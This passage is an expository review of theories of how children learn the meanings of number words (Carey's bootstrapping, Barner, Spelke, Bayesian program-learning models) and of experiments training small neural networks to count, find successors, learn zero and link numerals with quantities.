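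A parrot provides some evidence that a learner can infer quantity from order. Irene Pepperberg had trained Alex, an African grey, for more than thirty years. He knew "one" to "six" as names for set sizes, which he had learned out of order, starting with "three" and "four", and he could name the digits 1 to 6. Pepperberg then taught him names for the digits 7 and 8, and that 6 is smaller than 7 and 7 smaller than 8. Nobody taught him to use those names for sets of seven or eight objects. Carey reports that he named a set of seven correctly the first time anyone asked, and that in a later test he picked out the set of seven or eight blocks on 11 of 12 trials.

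Alex's training would have allowed 7 to mean any amount above six, so he went beyond his evidence when he took it to mean exactly seven, and he got no feedback on his answers. But he was one bird with an exceptional education. He had also never learned to recite a count list, so his success supports the idea that a learner can infer quantity from order, but doesn't show that the learner has to memorise a list first.

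In a study relevant to the alignment step, four young rhesus macaques learned to choose the larger of two dot arrays on some days and, on alternate days, the later of two symbols in an arbitrary list of 21. Higher choices earned more juice. When the monkeys first had to choose between dots and a symbol, they picked the one worth more juice. Lining up two ordered series may therefore come easily to primates, although the monkeys never worked out the value of a new symbol from its place in the list.

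### Other sources for the meaning of number words

Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, doubts that children get integer concepts by mapping a partly understood set of symbols onto quantities, and looks for other ways language could help. Barner (2017), in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*, describes the alternative that Spelke had earlier developed with Sanna Tsivkin. In this account, children attach each of the words "one" to "four" to both parallel individuation and the approximate number system. Parallel individuation supplies exactness, while the approximate number system supplies the idea that a set as a whole has a size, and also works for large sets. The shared words link the two systems, and the child notices that each step in the count is a step in both.

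Carey leaves approximate quantity out of the first leap because children seem to connect words above "five" with rough amounts only about six months after they work out counting. This doesn't settle her dispute with Spelke, whose account requires the connection only for the first few number words, where the approximate number system can distinguish neighbouring numbers.

Some psychologists give the sense of approximate quantity a much larger role. Randy Gallistel and Rochel Gelman proposed in 1992 that number words take their meaning directly from it. Barner objects that a continuous scale, however precise, has no unit to serve as "one more". Gallistel has since suggested that the system behind this sense may use discrete steps smaller than whole numbers. That would still leave unexplained how children group those steps into ones.

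In 2008 Gelman and Gallistel, with Alan Leslie, added an innate rule, S(x) = x + ONE. This avoids Fodor's problem because the child has the successor function from birth. Barner replies that the rule leaves little role for the approximate number system and is hard to reconcile with what children can't do. Once she can count, a child born with the rule shouldn't need help to see that adding one apple to five makes six. A nativist can say that the slow part is connecting the rule with words, but then most of the observed development still needs a separate theory.

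Barner's own proposal treats small and large number words as two unrelated problems. "One", "two" and "three" express concepts that children already use for grammar, which would explain why bilingual children have to learn these words separately in each language. Attention limits children to three or four sounds or actions, just as it does with objects, so in Barner's view the limit doesn't show that these meanings are built from representations of objects.

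He also distinguishes a precise meaning from an exact one. A one-knower may already link "two" with pairs, but she treats "two" as exact only when she knows "three" and can reason that a speaker who meant three would have said "three". This agrees with studies using pictures, in which researchers have found that children have partial knowledge of numbers just above their level.

For larger numbers, Barner thinks that children first count by rote and learn the logic of counting through years of practice. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012) gave the successor test to children who could already produce large sets by counting. Those who could count no higher than 19 mostly guessed, even for sets of four or five, although they knew which word comes after "four". Children who could count past 30 did well with the smallest numbers but still struggled with larger ones. If these children had learned to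 count through a single insight about the whole list, they should have succeeded with every number on it.

Barner suggests that children get much of the practice from addition. When young children are asked to combine five objects and three, they count all eight from one, even if they have been told that the first group has five. They start from five and continue "six, seven, eight" only at about age five or six, and teaching them to do so earlier takes several sessions over weeks. Children learn from each such problem how adding one changes a known total.

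Two related Amazonian languages provide a historical parallel. Speakers of Dâw show four by holding up fingers in pairs and saying that the number "has a sibling". For five, they add the thumb and say that it "has no sibling". Speakers of Hup use similar expressions as their ordinary words for "three" and "four", with no gesture. In Hup, labels for tallies seem to have become number words.

The results on the successor test are a serious problem for the timing in Carey's theory, because in 2014 she still held that the inference about "one more" separates cardinal-principle knowers from subset-knowers. They are less of a problem for the idea of bootstrapping. Barner also thinks that children generalise from the order of a memorised list to the sizes of sets. He differs from Carey about how many examples children need, and he thinks that their knowledge of "one", "two" and "three" contributes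 nothing special.

### Searching for a counting program

*Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) presents a computer model of the learning problem. The learner searches for a short program, built from simple operations, that takes a set of objects and returns the right number word. Some operations recognise sets of exactly one, two or three objects. Others remove an object from a set, combine conditions with "if", "and" and "not", or move to the next word in the count list. The successor function is not one of the operations provided. A program may also be recursive, meaning that it can call itself.

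A two-knower has a program that answers "one" for one object, "two" for two, and nothing otherwise. A child who understands counting has this one:

word(S) = "one", if S has exactly one member

word(S) = next(word(S with one member removed)), otherwise

Given five crackers, the program removes them one at a time until a single cracker is left, which it labels "one". It then moves one word along the list of number words for each cracker it removed, through "two", "three" and "four" to "five". No part of the program is specific to five, and it works for every word in the list.

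The learner scores every program by Bayes' rule:

P(program | data) ∝ P(data | program) × P(program)

The last term is the program's probability before the learner hears any data. It is higher for shorter programs, and an extra penalty lowers it for recursive ones. The other term measures how well the program predicts the words the learner hears. Piantadosi and colleagues took the frequencies of those words from recorded speech to English-speaking children, in which "one" is far more common than "two", and "two" is far more common than "three".

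With a ten-word list and the main simulation's settings, a program that returns the word the learner hears gives that word a probability of 0.775. A program with no answer gives it 0.1, and one with a wrong answer gives it 0.025. Because a wrong answer lowers the probability more than no answer does, the best choice early on is a simple program that gets "one" right and has no answer for other sets, as a child who is a one-knower does.

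The three-knower's program and the recursive one both return the right word for sets of one, two or three, so these examples don't favour either. When someone says "five" about five objects, the recursive program gives the word 7.75 times as much probability as the three-knower's program does. In the main simulation, the penalty for recursion is a factor of about e⁻²⁵. If we ignore the programs' lengths and any mislabelled sets, the learner needs twelve or thirteen such examples to make up for this penalty. Adults seldom use the higher number words with small children, so the examples accumulate slowly. Once there are enough, the learner switches to the recursive program, which handles the whole list.

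The model went through the one-, two- and three-knower stages in the right order before this switch, but the researchers set the size of the penalty themselves. With no penalty, the switch came soon after "one", and with a very large penalty there was a long four-knower stage. A wide range of penalties in between produced the right pattern, so the penalty didn't have to be chosen precisely. The result also depends on the model's stock of operations. The researchers report that removing the ones that recognise two and three objects makes the switch happen earlier.

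Carey doesn't accept this model as bootstrapping because it starts with concepts of one, two and three objects and a powerful logic, and only combines them, which Fodor said is all a learner can do. It also learns each program independently, so knowing "two" doesn't help it learn "five". She also finds it unrealistic that a child would consider more than 11,000 hypotheses. This last criticism is weaker than the others, because the figure is the number of high-scoring programs that the researchers kept to calculate probabilities, and they present the model as an ideal learner, not as a description of the child's thinking.

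Rule and Piantadosi defend the idea that people can form new concepts by combining existing ones. They agree with Fodor that writing programs in Python can't increase what the language can express. But they think human thought probably has all the expressive power it could use from the start, so learning doesn't need to add any. People are instead limited by time and memory, and finding a useful combination changes what they can think in practice. Rule and Piantadosi also argue that most concepts have internal structure, which Fodor denied, and that having a concept is a matter of degree.

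This is a persuasive account of how someone can learn *five* even if the parts of the concept were available all along. It doesn't establish which parts children have. Piantadosi and colleagues' model shows that one particular set of parts would be enough, but not that two-year-olds have them.

### Inventing a new kind of number

In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues try to build a model closer to Carey's description. They borrow from programming the notion of a type, which is a set of possible values and the operations that apply to them. A learner begins with one type for parallel individuation and one for approximate quantity. Number words form a third, incomplete type, with an order but no operations of their own.

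Three-knowers have learned the meanings of "one", "two" and "three" from small sets of objects. Storing these meanings as three separate facts takes more memory than storing the pattern they share, which is that each next word in the count list means one more object. A learner who notices this pattern needs to store only the meaning of "one", the list, and the rule. A learner who knows only "one" and "two" has seen a single step, which isn't enough to show a pattern, so in this model the learner has no reason to adopt the rule before learning "three".

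The rule soon fails because parallel individuation can't add an object to a set of four. The learner therefore invents a new type in which number words are themselves values. "Five" becomes add(four, one), and the learner can work with it without picturing five things. Das and colleagues believe this answers Fodor, since the new type wasn't among the learner's original ones.

The model rates each possible system of representations, L, by how useful it is for a set of tasks, T:

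U(L; T) = γ₁(t) A(L; T) − γ₂ C_m(L) − γ₃ C_c(L; T) − γ₄

The utility of a system is its accuracy on the tasks (A) minus penalties for the memory (C_m) and computation (C_c) it requires, and minus a constant. The γs set how much each part counts. The weight on accuracy grows with time (t), so older learners accept systems that need more memory and computation if they are more accurate. A separate discovery penalty makes the learner unlikely to try a system very different from its present one. Noticing the pattern in the first three words lowers this penalty.

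Because the model considers how much computation each method takes, it can explain why some children pass the give-a-number task but fail the successor test. At first they may add one to seven by counting from one to seven and then one more, which is so laborious that they give up and guess. Later they learn quicker methods. This is a plausible alternative to Barner's view that these children don't understand the logic at all, although both accounts predict poor scores at first and better ones with practice.

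The two models make different predictions about what helps a three-knower reach the cardinal principle. In Piantadosi and colleagues' model, more examples of one, two and three objects can't speed up the move, because the three-knower's program already accounts for them, whereas in Das and colleagues' model they can, because practice with small numbers makes the pattern easier to find. Das and colleagues report that extra counting with low numbers sped up the move in an intervention study by Gibson, Gunderson and Levine (2020).

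This is good evidence against a learner that responds only to how well its program fits the words it hears, but weaker evidence for the invention of types. Extra counting also gives a child practice at the routine, which Barner would expect to help, and it may draw her attention to number. A better test would give three-knowers the same amount of counting practice in different forms, only some of which made it easy to see that the next word means one more object.

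Das and colleagues' model also depends a good deal on its builders' decisions. They wrote out in advance the 75 systems it chooses among, and they made the decisive leap easier over time. Fodor could object that the general ability to invent types is itself a space of possibilities that the learner has from the start. Das and colleagues accept that people have such an ability, but argue that most of what it could produce stays out of reach until something in the learner's surroundings, such as a count list, suggests it. Because this argument concerns which thoughts a learner can reach, it puts them closer to Rule and Piantadosi than their phrase "truly new thoughts" suggests.

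### A number system that loops

Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield raised a different problem for bootstrapping in 2006. Suppose a child has learned exactly what "one" to "ten" mean. Everything she knows fits the ordinary integers, but it also fits a system that loops like the hours on a clock, in which "eleven" means one, "twelve" means two, and so on. They argued that a child who never considers the looping system must already have something equivalent to the integers in mind, so she can't have acquired them by bootstrapping.

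At least one child has considered the idea that counting returns to zero after the last number. Piantadosi and colleagues quote an interview from 1991 in which a child known as D.S. said that numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine". Asked what happens then, D.S. answered, "You go back to zero." When the experimenter suggested a million one hundred, D.S. wished there were such a number but insisted there wasn't.

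Piantadosi and colleagues answer that a looping program is longer than the ordinary counting program, because it needs an extra condition to return to the start. It also gives wrong answers for sets beyond the loop. To show that they hadn't ruled loops out, they gave the model data in which sets of six went with "one", sets of seven with "two", and so on. The model learned the loop, with some help from search steps designed to find such programs. The model therefore favors the integers for their simplicity, given the operations it starts with. The researchers acknowledge that their answer would fail if counting round a loop were a basic ability of small children.

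Piantadosi and colleagues' answer also covers only half of the problem, because it assumes a list in which every step leads to a new word. If "fifty" were followed by "one", the ordinary counting program would go back to the start of the list. They suggest, reasonably, that a learner who has met fifty new words in a row will expect a fifty-first, but they didn't build this expectation into the model.

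Carey replies that every theory of learning faces this problem, since any finite evidence fits endless strange rules. She says children consider few of these rules because they are comparing two particular structures in a narrow setting. She also has less to explain than Rips and colleagues suppose, since in her theory the child's first generalization covers only the number words they already know. But she still has to explain how the child later rules out a number system that loops back at some point beyond those words.

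Barner's more specific answer is that a sense of approximate quantity can rule out loops, although it can't define any single integer. By age five, children connect later number words with larger amounts. In any loop, whether in the words or in their meanings, the amount drops at some point from large to small, and even an infant could tell fifty objects from one. This seems the best of the answers because it relies on an ability that children certainly have.

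Barner proposes that children rule out a number list that simply ends by noticing how English builds number words. A child who has counted through several decades can see that "one" to "nine" repeat after "twenty", "thirty" and "forty", and that after "one hundred" the whole list starts again within a larger one. In one study, the children who passed the successor test and said that numbers never end could on average count to at least 80, though this is only a correlation. The pattern could also mislead a child, because the last digit does repeat in a loop, as do some components of the number representations in language models.

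### What the theories predict for a learner that has only text

A language model trained only on text never sees sets of objects, and it starts with neither parallel individuation nor an approximate number system. It gets a far longer count list than any child does, along with plural endings, written sums, and passages that list several things and then give their number. The theories were developed to explain children's learning, so applying them to a language model takes some guesswork, but they suggest different outcomes.

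On Carey's account, a learner trained only on text has the placeholders, which are the number words in order, but lacks the models of small sets to match them to. It should learn that "five" follows "four", and even that people write "five is one more than four", but it would know both only as relations among words. Lists of named things might take the place of small sets, and the learner could then reach the idea of integer. But it would have no reason to learn exactly three or four number words one at a time first, because that limit comes from a child's attention.

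Piantadosi and colleagues' model treats sets of crackers and sets of names on a page alike. The learner should master number words roughly in order of frequency, and switch to a general rule when the rule becomes simpler than a list of separate cases. What counts as simple may differ for a network. A network with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step indefinitely in a single pass, so it may keep storing separate cases for much longer than a child would.

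Das and colleagues' theory implies that extra passages of counting up to three should help the learner generalise to larger numbers, while Piantadosi and colleagues' model implies they should not. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a network on texts that differ only in those passages.

Barner's theory is the most favourable to the idea that a network could learn the concept of integer from text, because text is full of counting procedures and base-ten numerals. It predicts that a learner will count correctly long before grasping the general rule, and that success will spread slowly from small numbers to large ones. But the theory relies on a sense of amount to stop the learner from concluding that numbers eventually loop back to the start. A learner without that sense would lack this protection, unless training on text gave it something similar.

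If number words get their meaning from a sense of approximate quantity, whether a network can learn that meaning depends on whether text can supply that sense. If people are instead born with the successor function, a network that starts from random weights lacks that advantage. It might do well on numbers like those in its training text, but this theory gives no reason to expect it to succeed on longer ones.

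## Networks trained from scratch to count and calculate

The theories of how children learn number make predictions about a learner that has only text, but these are hard to test on a commercial language model, because its training text contains so much arithmetic that nobody can tell which sums are new to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a small network from random weights and choosing every example it trains on. They hold some problems back for the test, so the network can't solve those by memorising the answers.

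Success on problems held back from training can still mean different things. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that learned to give any requested digit of a whole number below 1,000 written in another base. In base 8, for example, 83 becomes 123, because it is one 64, two 8s and three 1s. The networks were right 99.83 per cent of the time on combinations of number and base that they had not seen, but all of these combinations lay within the range of the training examples.

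In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a small transformer solved new single-digit problems such as 5 + 7 perfectly, but its accuracy fell sharply when a problem included a number from 10 to 19. It had learned to fill gaps between its examples but had not learned to add in general. The successor function applies to every whole number, so the most informative experiments test networks on numbers outside their training range.

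### The give-a-number task for networks

Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, gave networks a simplified version of the give-a-number task. The objects were the 1s in a row of forty 1s and 0s. A network received a number N, picked positions one at a time, then signalled that it was done. It earned five points for picking exactly N objects, and lost points for picking too many, too few, or an empty position. The training program adjusted the weights to make rewarded choices more likely, without showing the network how to count.

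The networks had a good deal of help. The researchers had already trained a separate module to recite a list of 15 number codes, much as a child learns the count list before she knows what it means. During the task, this module recited one code per step and the network could pick one object per step, so the codes and objects were already synchronized. The network mainly had to learn when to stop.

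Dulberg and colleagues compared three main designs. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network, which takes its inputs one at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. A transformer processes all the inputs so far at once. The third, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, is an LSTM with a separate memory that it can search. The researchers trained 30 copies of each on requests for one to ten objects. They counted a number as learned when a copy got it right 66 per cent of the time, which is close to the rule used for children.

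| Design | Time needed for each new number | Copies that learned all of one to ten | Requests for 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Longer and longer | 25 of 30 | Failed |
| Transformer | About the same | 3 of 30 | Failed |
| Memory network | Gradual at first, then very short | 30 of 30 | Generalised |

Only the memory network's progress resembled a child's. It learned the first few numbers one after another and then the rest quickly, with the shift coming at 4.4 on average. It could also hand over 11 to 15 objects, although it had never been trained with more than ten.

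The memory explains the difference. At the start of a trial, the network stores the code for the requested number with a label. At each later step, it compares the module's current code with the codes in memory. When the count reaches the requested number, the codes match, the memory returns the label, and the network stops. The label is the same for three and thirteen, so a network that has learned to stop at it can give any number on its list.

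*The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of built-in bias a relational bottleneck. The part of the network that makes decisions receives information about whether two things match, and little or nothing about what they are. In the give-a-number experiment the bottleneck was looser than usual, because the decision-making part also received the number codes directly. It could have learned a separate response to each code, as the LSTM apparently did, but it used the memory.

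Dulberg and colleagues also built a simpler network whose only information about the numbers was how similar the current code was to the requested one. It generalised even better than the memory network, but its learning curve had no clear bend. Comparing codes therefore seems to be what lets a network go beyond ten, while the memory network's sudden improvement may come from the difficulty of learning to use a memory. The network with the most child-like learning curve was not the one that generalised best, so it is hard to infer a mechanism from a learning curve.

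The resemblance to children is weaker in other ways. Nothing in the memory network corresponds to the limit of parallel individuation. The training schedule also imposed an order by introducing each new number only after the network had learned the one before. Dulberg and colleagues report that networks learned in the same order without this schedule, but they don't show those results. Such models don't always learn numbers in order, and they cite an earlier network, trained to imitate a teacher on several counting tasks, that learned to give one object only after it had learned to give the other numbers.

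Dulberg and colleagues' network learned a procedure that works for every number on its list, but nobody trained it to judge which of two numbers is larger or what happens when one object joins a set. A child who has just become a cardinal-principle knower may likewise have learned a reliable routine and little else. The experiment shows that a sudden improvement on the task doesn't require a general insight into number, though it can't establish that children learn this way.

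### Counting past the training range

The module in that experiment supplied the next number at every step. In *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, Chang and Bisk (2024) made networks keep the count themselves. Given a row of identical letters, the network had to output a running total, such as "1 2 3" for "a a a". Training rows had up to 50 letters and test rows had 51 to 100.

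A network can't answer "73" if that token never appeared in its training data, so Chang and Bisk first added the list of numbers up to 100. The transformers learned to reproduce the list perfectly but scored 0 per cent on counts above 50. Like Emma, they could produce the number words in order but couldn't use them to count.

Chang and Bisk then started some rows with a number and had the network count on from there, so that "45 a a a" led to 46, 47 and 48. In training, the networks now counted with every number up to 100, but no row had more than 50 letters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers beyond the training range, for the best of five training runs.

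| Network | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mamba (newer recurrent design) | 8 | 100 | 98 |
| RWKV (newer recurrent design) | 29 | 31 | 94 |
| Transformer, rotary positions | 38 | 93 | 99 |
| Transformer, learned positions | 51 | 28 | 52 |
| Transformer, no position signal | 17 | 25 | 46 |

The older recurrent networks succeed because they take in one letter at a time and can count 73 letters by moving to the next number 73 times. The training rows had already covered every such step up to 100, and a longer row only repeats them. The newer recurrent designs simplify the step from one hidden state to the next so that training can run in parallel, and Chang and Bisk suspect this simplification is why they count less reliably.

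A transformer can't count by adding one for each letter, because it has a fixed number of layers. It also needs a signal, called a positional embedding, to mark each token's position in the row, and how well it counted depended heavily on the form of that signal. The rotary form, which encodes position by rotating the lists of numbers that the network compares, did best in these tests. But it failed when test rows were four times as long as training rows, and a transformer using it couldn't learn to count in repeating cycles of ten even within the training range.

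Transformers can still generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports at least 93.8 per cent accuracy on longer inputs in tasks that depend on whether a count reaches a threshold, for thresholds from 2 to 64. The same transformers did not generalise reliably on parity, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) prove in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* that some simple transformers generalise when shorter training inputs can reproduce what happens inside the network on a long one. That condition is easier to meet for a count of "at least eight" than for a count of "exactly 73".

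The older networks' perfect scores are easy to overrate, because none of these networks could name a number after 100. They counted by carrying the last number forward and moving one place along a known list, which is a correct way to count and roughly what a child who has just learned the cardinal principle does.

### Learning what comes next

A network needs some grasp of how numerals work to name numbers it hasn't practised. In *Understanding the Countably Infinite*, Gupta and Varma (2023) trained two small networks on the successor function alone. Given a number from 0 to 98, the network had to output the next one. The researchers trained each network 25 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the numbers, and tested it on the rest.

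One network had one input unit and one output unit for each number, like a child who has memorised the count list as unrelated words. It got every training question right and every test question wrong. The other network represented tens and ones separately, using one unit for the three tens in 37 and another for the seven ones. It got 93 per cent of the training questions right and 24 per cent of the test questions, or about five of the twenty numbers it hadn't seen.

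The memorising network was bound to score zero. If training leaves out the pair 37 and 38, the network never receives 37 as an input or has 38 as a correct answer, so it can't connect them. In the other network, 37 shares one unit with 36 and another with 47, so what the network learns about those numbers can carry over to 37. The comparison therefore supports Barner's view that the repeating structure of numerals helps learners generalise. It also shows that the structure isn't enough. For nine numbers in ten, the rule is to keep the tens the same and add one to the ones, but the network still got most of these wrong.

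Gupta and Varma also examined the networks' hidden states. In the network that separated tens from ones, neighbouring numbers had similar hidden states, except where the tens digit changed. The steps from 9 to 10, from 19 to 20 and so on were large and pointed in roughly the same direction, as if the network used a common operation to start each new ten. The memorising network showed no such pattern. The large steps are consistent with the idea that a child may find it harder to say what follows 29 than what follows 28.

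In another simulation, the researchers added 20 numbers at a time to imitate a child who gradually meets larger ones. The network kept getting more accurate on small numbers as it began to learn larger ones, but it still performed poorly on 81 to 99 after extra training. Children also learn small numbers before larger ones, but the network had simply had more practice with the small ones.

Networks with a suitable design can generalise much better. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reviews attempts to make transformers do longer sums than they trained on. With special formats, such as writing the answer backwards, transformers typically manage sums two or three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes networks built to work through a written sum in small steps. After training on numbers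 of at most three digits, several of them could add numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest the researchers tried. Such a network takes about fifty million steps to add two numbers that each consist of 5,000 nines.

These small networks can show that a particular design and training are enough to produce an ability, but not that children do it the same way, especially since several very different designs generalise. Their failures may be more useful to psychologists. Chang and Bisk's transformers had the list up to 100 and plenty of practice at counting to 50, but they didn't combine the two. Carey's bootstrapping depends on this step. Since the networks show that having both parts isn't enough, the theory has to explain what in the child makes the step happen. The memory network's comparison of codes is one candidate.

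### Arithmetic without zero

In all of these experiments, the networks had seen the tested numbers during training. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a network could work out how to use a number left out of its training. They chose zero, which people took a very long time to accept as a number. The Babylonians used a mark to show an empty place in a numeral, but the first formal definition of zero as a number came in the seventh century, from the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta.

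The networks trained on 10,000 problems that added and subtracted two to four single digits, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. No training problem had zero to the left of the equals sign or as its answer. The networks did practice writing the digit 0, in answers such as 10 and 20. The test used only problems involving zero, such as 2 + 6 + 0 and 3 − 3.

A learner could in principle have solved these problems. The last digits of the answers 10, 11 and 12 run 0, 1, 2, which suggests that 0 comes just before 1. The training problems also included cases like 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 − 4 = −1, whose answers have an obvious gap between them.

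Some psychologists think that language helps children form number concepts, so Zeng and colleagues also tested whether training on text helps a network. They needed text that didn't teach arithmetic, so they took OpenWebText, a large collection of English web pages, and turned numerals below one million into words, so that "100%" became "one hundred percent". They then discarded every document that still contained mathematical symbols or other material that wasn't ordinary language, except for dates and times in common formats. This left about 45 per cent of the documents. A network trained on this text assigned far lower probability to arithmetic than one trained on the unfiltered text, which suggests that the filter worked.

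Three of the four networks compared were the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. One of these had first trained on the filtered text, one on unfiltered text, and one on no text. The fourth network was much smaller and also had no language training. All four learned the ordinary problems but not how to handle zero. Their accuracy on the test problems showed no sign of improving over 50,000 training steps, even as they got better at everything else.

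Two open language models with about a billion weights each, Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, also failed. Their training data already included arithmetic, so the researchers replaced the digits and signs with new tokens that the models had to learn. The models could have mapped the new tokens onto the arithmetic they had already learned, but they didn't do so for zero.

The breakdown of mistakes comes from a single training run. When the right answer was 0, the network most often wrote −1. When 0 appeared in the problem, the network usually answered as if the 0 were a 4 or 5, so 2 + 0 would come out as 6 or 7. It had apparently given the unknown digit the value of a typical one.

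A few examples were enough to change this. Zeng and colleagues mixed between 1 and 1,024 problems containing zero into the training set. With 64 of them, the network that had read the filtered text solved more than 60 per cent of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90 per cent. The network without language training also improved, but it needed more examples to reach the same accuracy. The researchers measured the saving as

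saving = 1 − (examples needed with language training ÷ examples needed without it)

Language training reduced the number of examples a network needed by an average of 48.5 per cent over five training runs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 41 to 56 per cent. At that rate, a network with language training would learn as much from 64 examples as one without it would from about 124.

It is less clear why the language training helped. The filtered text still contained words such as "nothing" and "none", and a network might connect these with the new digit. But training on a large body of text could also help a network learn almost any kind of sequence more quickly. One could test this by removing every passage about absence from the text and measuring again how much the training helps. Until someone does this, the result supports the idea that language training helps a network learn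 about zero, but not that it helps by supplying the concept.

Zeng and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with each of the digits from 1 to 9 left out in turn. The networks recovered the middle digits, 4, 5 and 6, most easily and did worst on 0, 1 and 9. To check whether 9 was hard because it is the last digit before a carry, the researchers switched to base 8, where the last digit is 7. In base 8, 0, 1 and 7 were the hardest.

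One explanation is that the networks interpolate, estimating a missing digit from those on either side. When 5 or 7 was missing, the network usually treated it as 6. Zero, unlike the digits in the middle, has a neighbour on only one side. The embeddings of 4 and 5 were also close to more of the other digits' embeddings than those of 0 and 9 were, which fits this explanation. As the researchers say, this is only initial evidence, because nobody has changed the embeddings to see whether the errors change too.

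If interpolation explains the results, zero was hard mostly because it is at the edge of the range of digits, and the difficulty had little to do with the idea of nothing or with preschoolers' doubts about whether zero is a number. The networks also had trouble with the largest digit, nine in base 10 and seven in base 8, which suggests that zero is not the special case Zeng and colleagues describe. Children can also learn about zero from empty plates and boxes, while the networks had only the digit. The experiment doesn't settle Fodor's claim that nobody can learn a new concept, because the networks learned to use zero from a few dozen examples but may have been able to represent it all along.

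The networks had to answer without writing down any intermediate steps, and the largest was tiny by current standards. Their failures therefore don't show what large systems can do. By December 2026 an AI system had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that one of its two proofs comes with a version that a computer can check. The zero experiment is useful because the researchers knew almost exactly what the networks had seen, which is impossible with a system trained on most of the internet.

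### Does a body help?

Children point at things and use their fingers when they learn to count, so some researchers think that a network with a body would learn number more easily. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) tested this in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, using a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm moved to each of one to ten coloured balls in turn, and at every stop the researchers recorded a picture and the arm's joint angles.

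The "embodied" network received the pictures and joint angles one step at a time. It had to predict the joint angles at each step and output the number of balls at the end. Two other networks received only visual input, one from the last picture and the other from an average of the features of all the pictures. With only 94 training sequences, the embodied network was right 96.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the network that received the last picture.

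Part of this gap comes from the networks' starting weights. In these versions, the part of each network that processes pictures had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This helped the embodied network but made the others worse. When every network started with random weights, the scores were 90.1 and 75.4 per cent.

Shangguan and colleagues then shuffled the joint angles between training sequences, so they no longer matched the pictures. The network could no longer predict the arm's movements well, but it counted just as accurately, scoring 96.6 per cent with the photograph training and 90.2 per cent without it. The researchers conclude that the robot's movements give the network no useful information about number, and they think that having to predict movement helps the network form better internal representations.

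A simpler explanation is that the embodied network counted its own steps and ignored what was in the pictures. This would give the right answer because a sequence with seven balls contained exactly seven pictures. The embodied network contained an LSTM, which can easily count steps. Neither of the picture-only networks had a recurrent memory, and averaging the pictures removes any record of how many there were. The researchers found that shuffling the joint angles didn't matter, as expected if the network was counting steps. They did not test an LSTM that receives the pictures in order without joint angles. If it did equally well, the advantage would come from memory and not from the body.

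The network also learned small numbers before large ones, even when Shangguan and colleagues presented the large ones first in each round of training. They take this as a sign that counting has a natural order of difficulty. But the training data contained about ten times as many sequences with one ball as with ten, and changing the order of presentation did not change those frequencies. The researchers acknowledge that this may confound the comparison with children. Training the network on more sequences with large numbers than with small ones would show whether it learns small numbers first because they are easier or because it gets more practice with them.

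As the network counted, its hidden state followed a roughly circular path, advancing about 30.6 degrees for each ball, almost as far as a clock's hour hand moves in an hour. A full circle would take just under twelve balls, so this works well up to ten even if the states repeat after that. The researchers didn't test longer sequences, so it is unknown whether the network would confuse thirteen with one.

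*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models already trained on pictures and text, and found that pointing at each object helped them count only if they could point precisely. This is a more direct test of the usual theory that pointing helps children keep track of what they have counted.

### Connecting numerals with quantities

Shangguan and colleagues' network learned to name quantities, but a child also has to connect the digit 7 with sets of seven things. *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment* (Strock, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of teaching this to a network modelled on the part of the brain's visual system that deals with number. The network first learned to identify which of two pictures had more dots, with one to nine dots in each, and then learned to connect dots with handwritten digits.

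One version of the network learned by comparison, for example by judging whether a picture of five dots or the digit 7 stood for more. The other learned to give the same label to seven dots and the digit 7, as a child does when an adult calls both "seven". The researchers then tested both versions on picking the larger of two digits, a task neither had been trained on. The version trained by comparison was right 82 per cent of the time and the version trained with labels 59 per cent, when guessing would give 50.

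The network's internal representations of digits and of dots each formed a line from small to large. The positions of the digits and the dots on their lines had a correlation of 0.94 after comparison training, but only 0.47 after label training. Strock and colleagues argue that this alignment allows the network to apply its knowledge of dots to digits.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on a correlation between alignment and performance across two kinds of training. The researchers didn't alter the alignment directly to see whether performance changed. The version of the network trained on comparisons also had an easier test. It had already learned that the digit 7 is more than five dots and less than eight, which places the digit in the right order, and it gave its answers in the same form as in training. Labels contain no information about order, so the network could learn all nine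 as unrelated categories. Children learn number words in a counted sequence, which neither version of the network had.

When the network then practised with digits alone, it became worse at comparing dots. In the version that had learned by comparison, accuracy on dots fell from above 94 per cent to about 75 per cent. Strock and colleagues relate this to evidence that the brain's responses to digits and quantities are similar in young children and diverge as they gain experience with symbols. But people get better at telling quantities apart as they grow up, while the network got worse. Unlike a child learning to read digits, the network had stopped practising with dots altogether.

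## Comparing networks' sense of quantity with people's

Adults and many networks compare small numbers almost without error, so accuracy alone reveals little about how either represents quantity. Psychologists therefore also measure how long people take to answer. Their results have become a common standard for comparing networks with people, although they concern a sense of amount rather than the concept of an integer.

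### The mental number line

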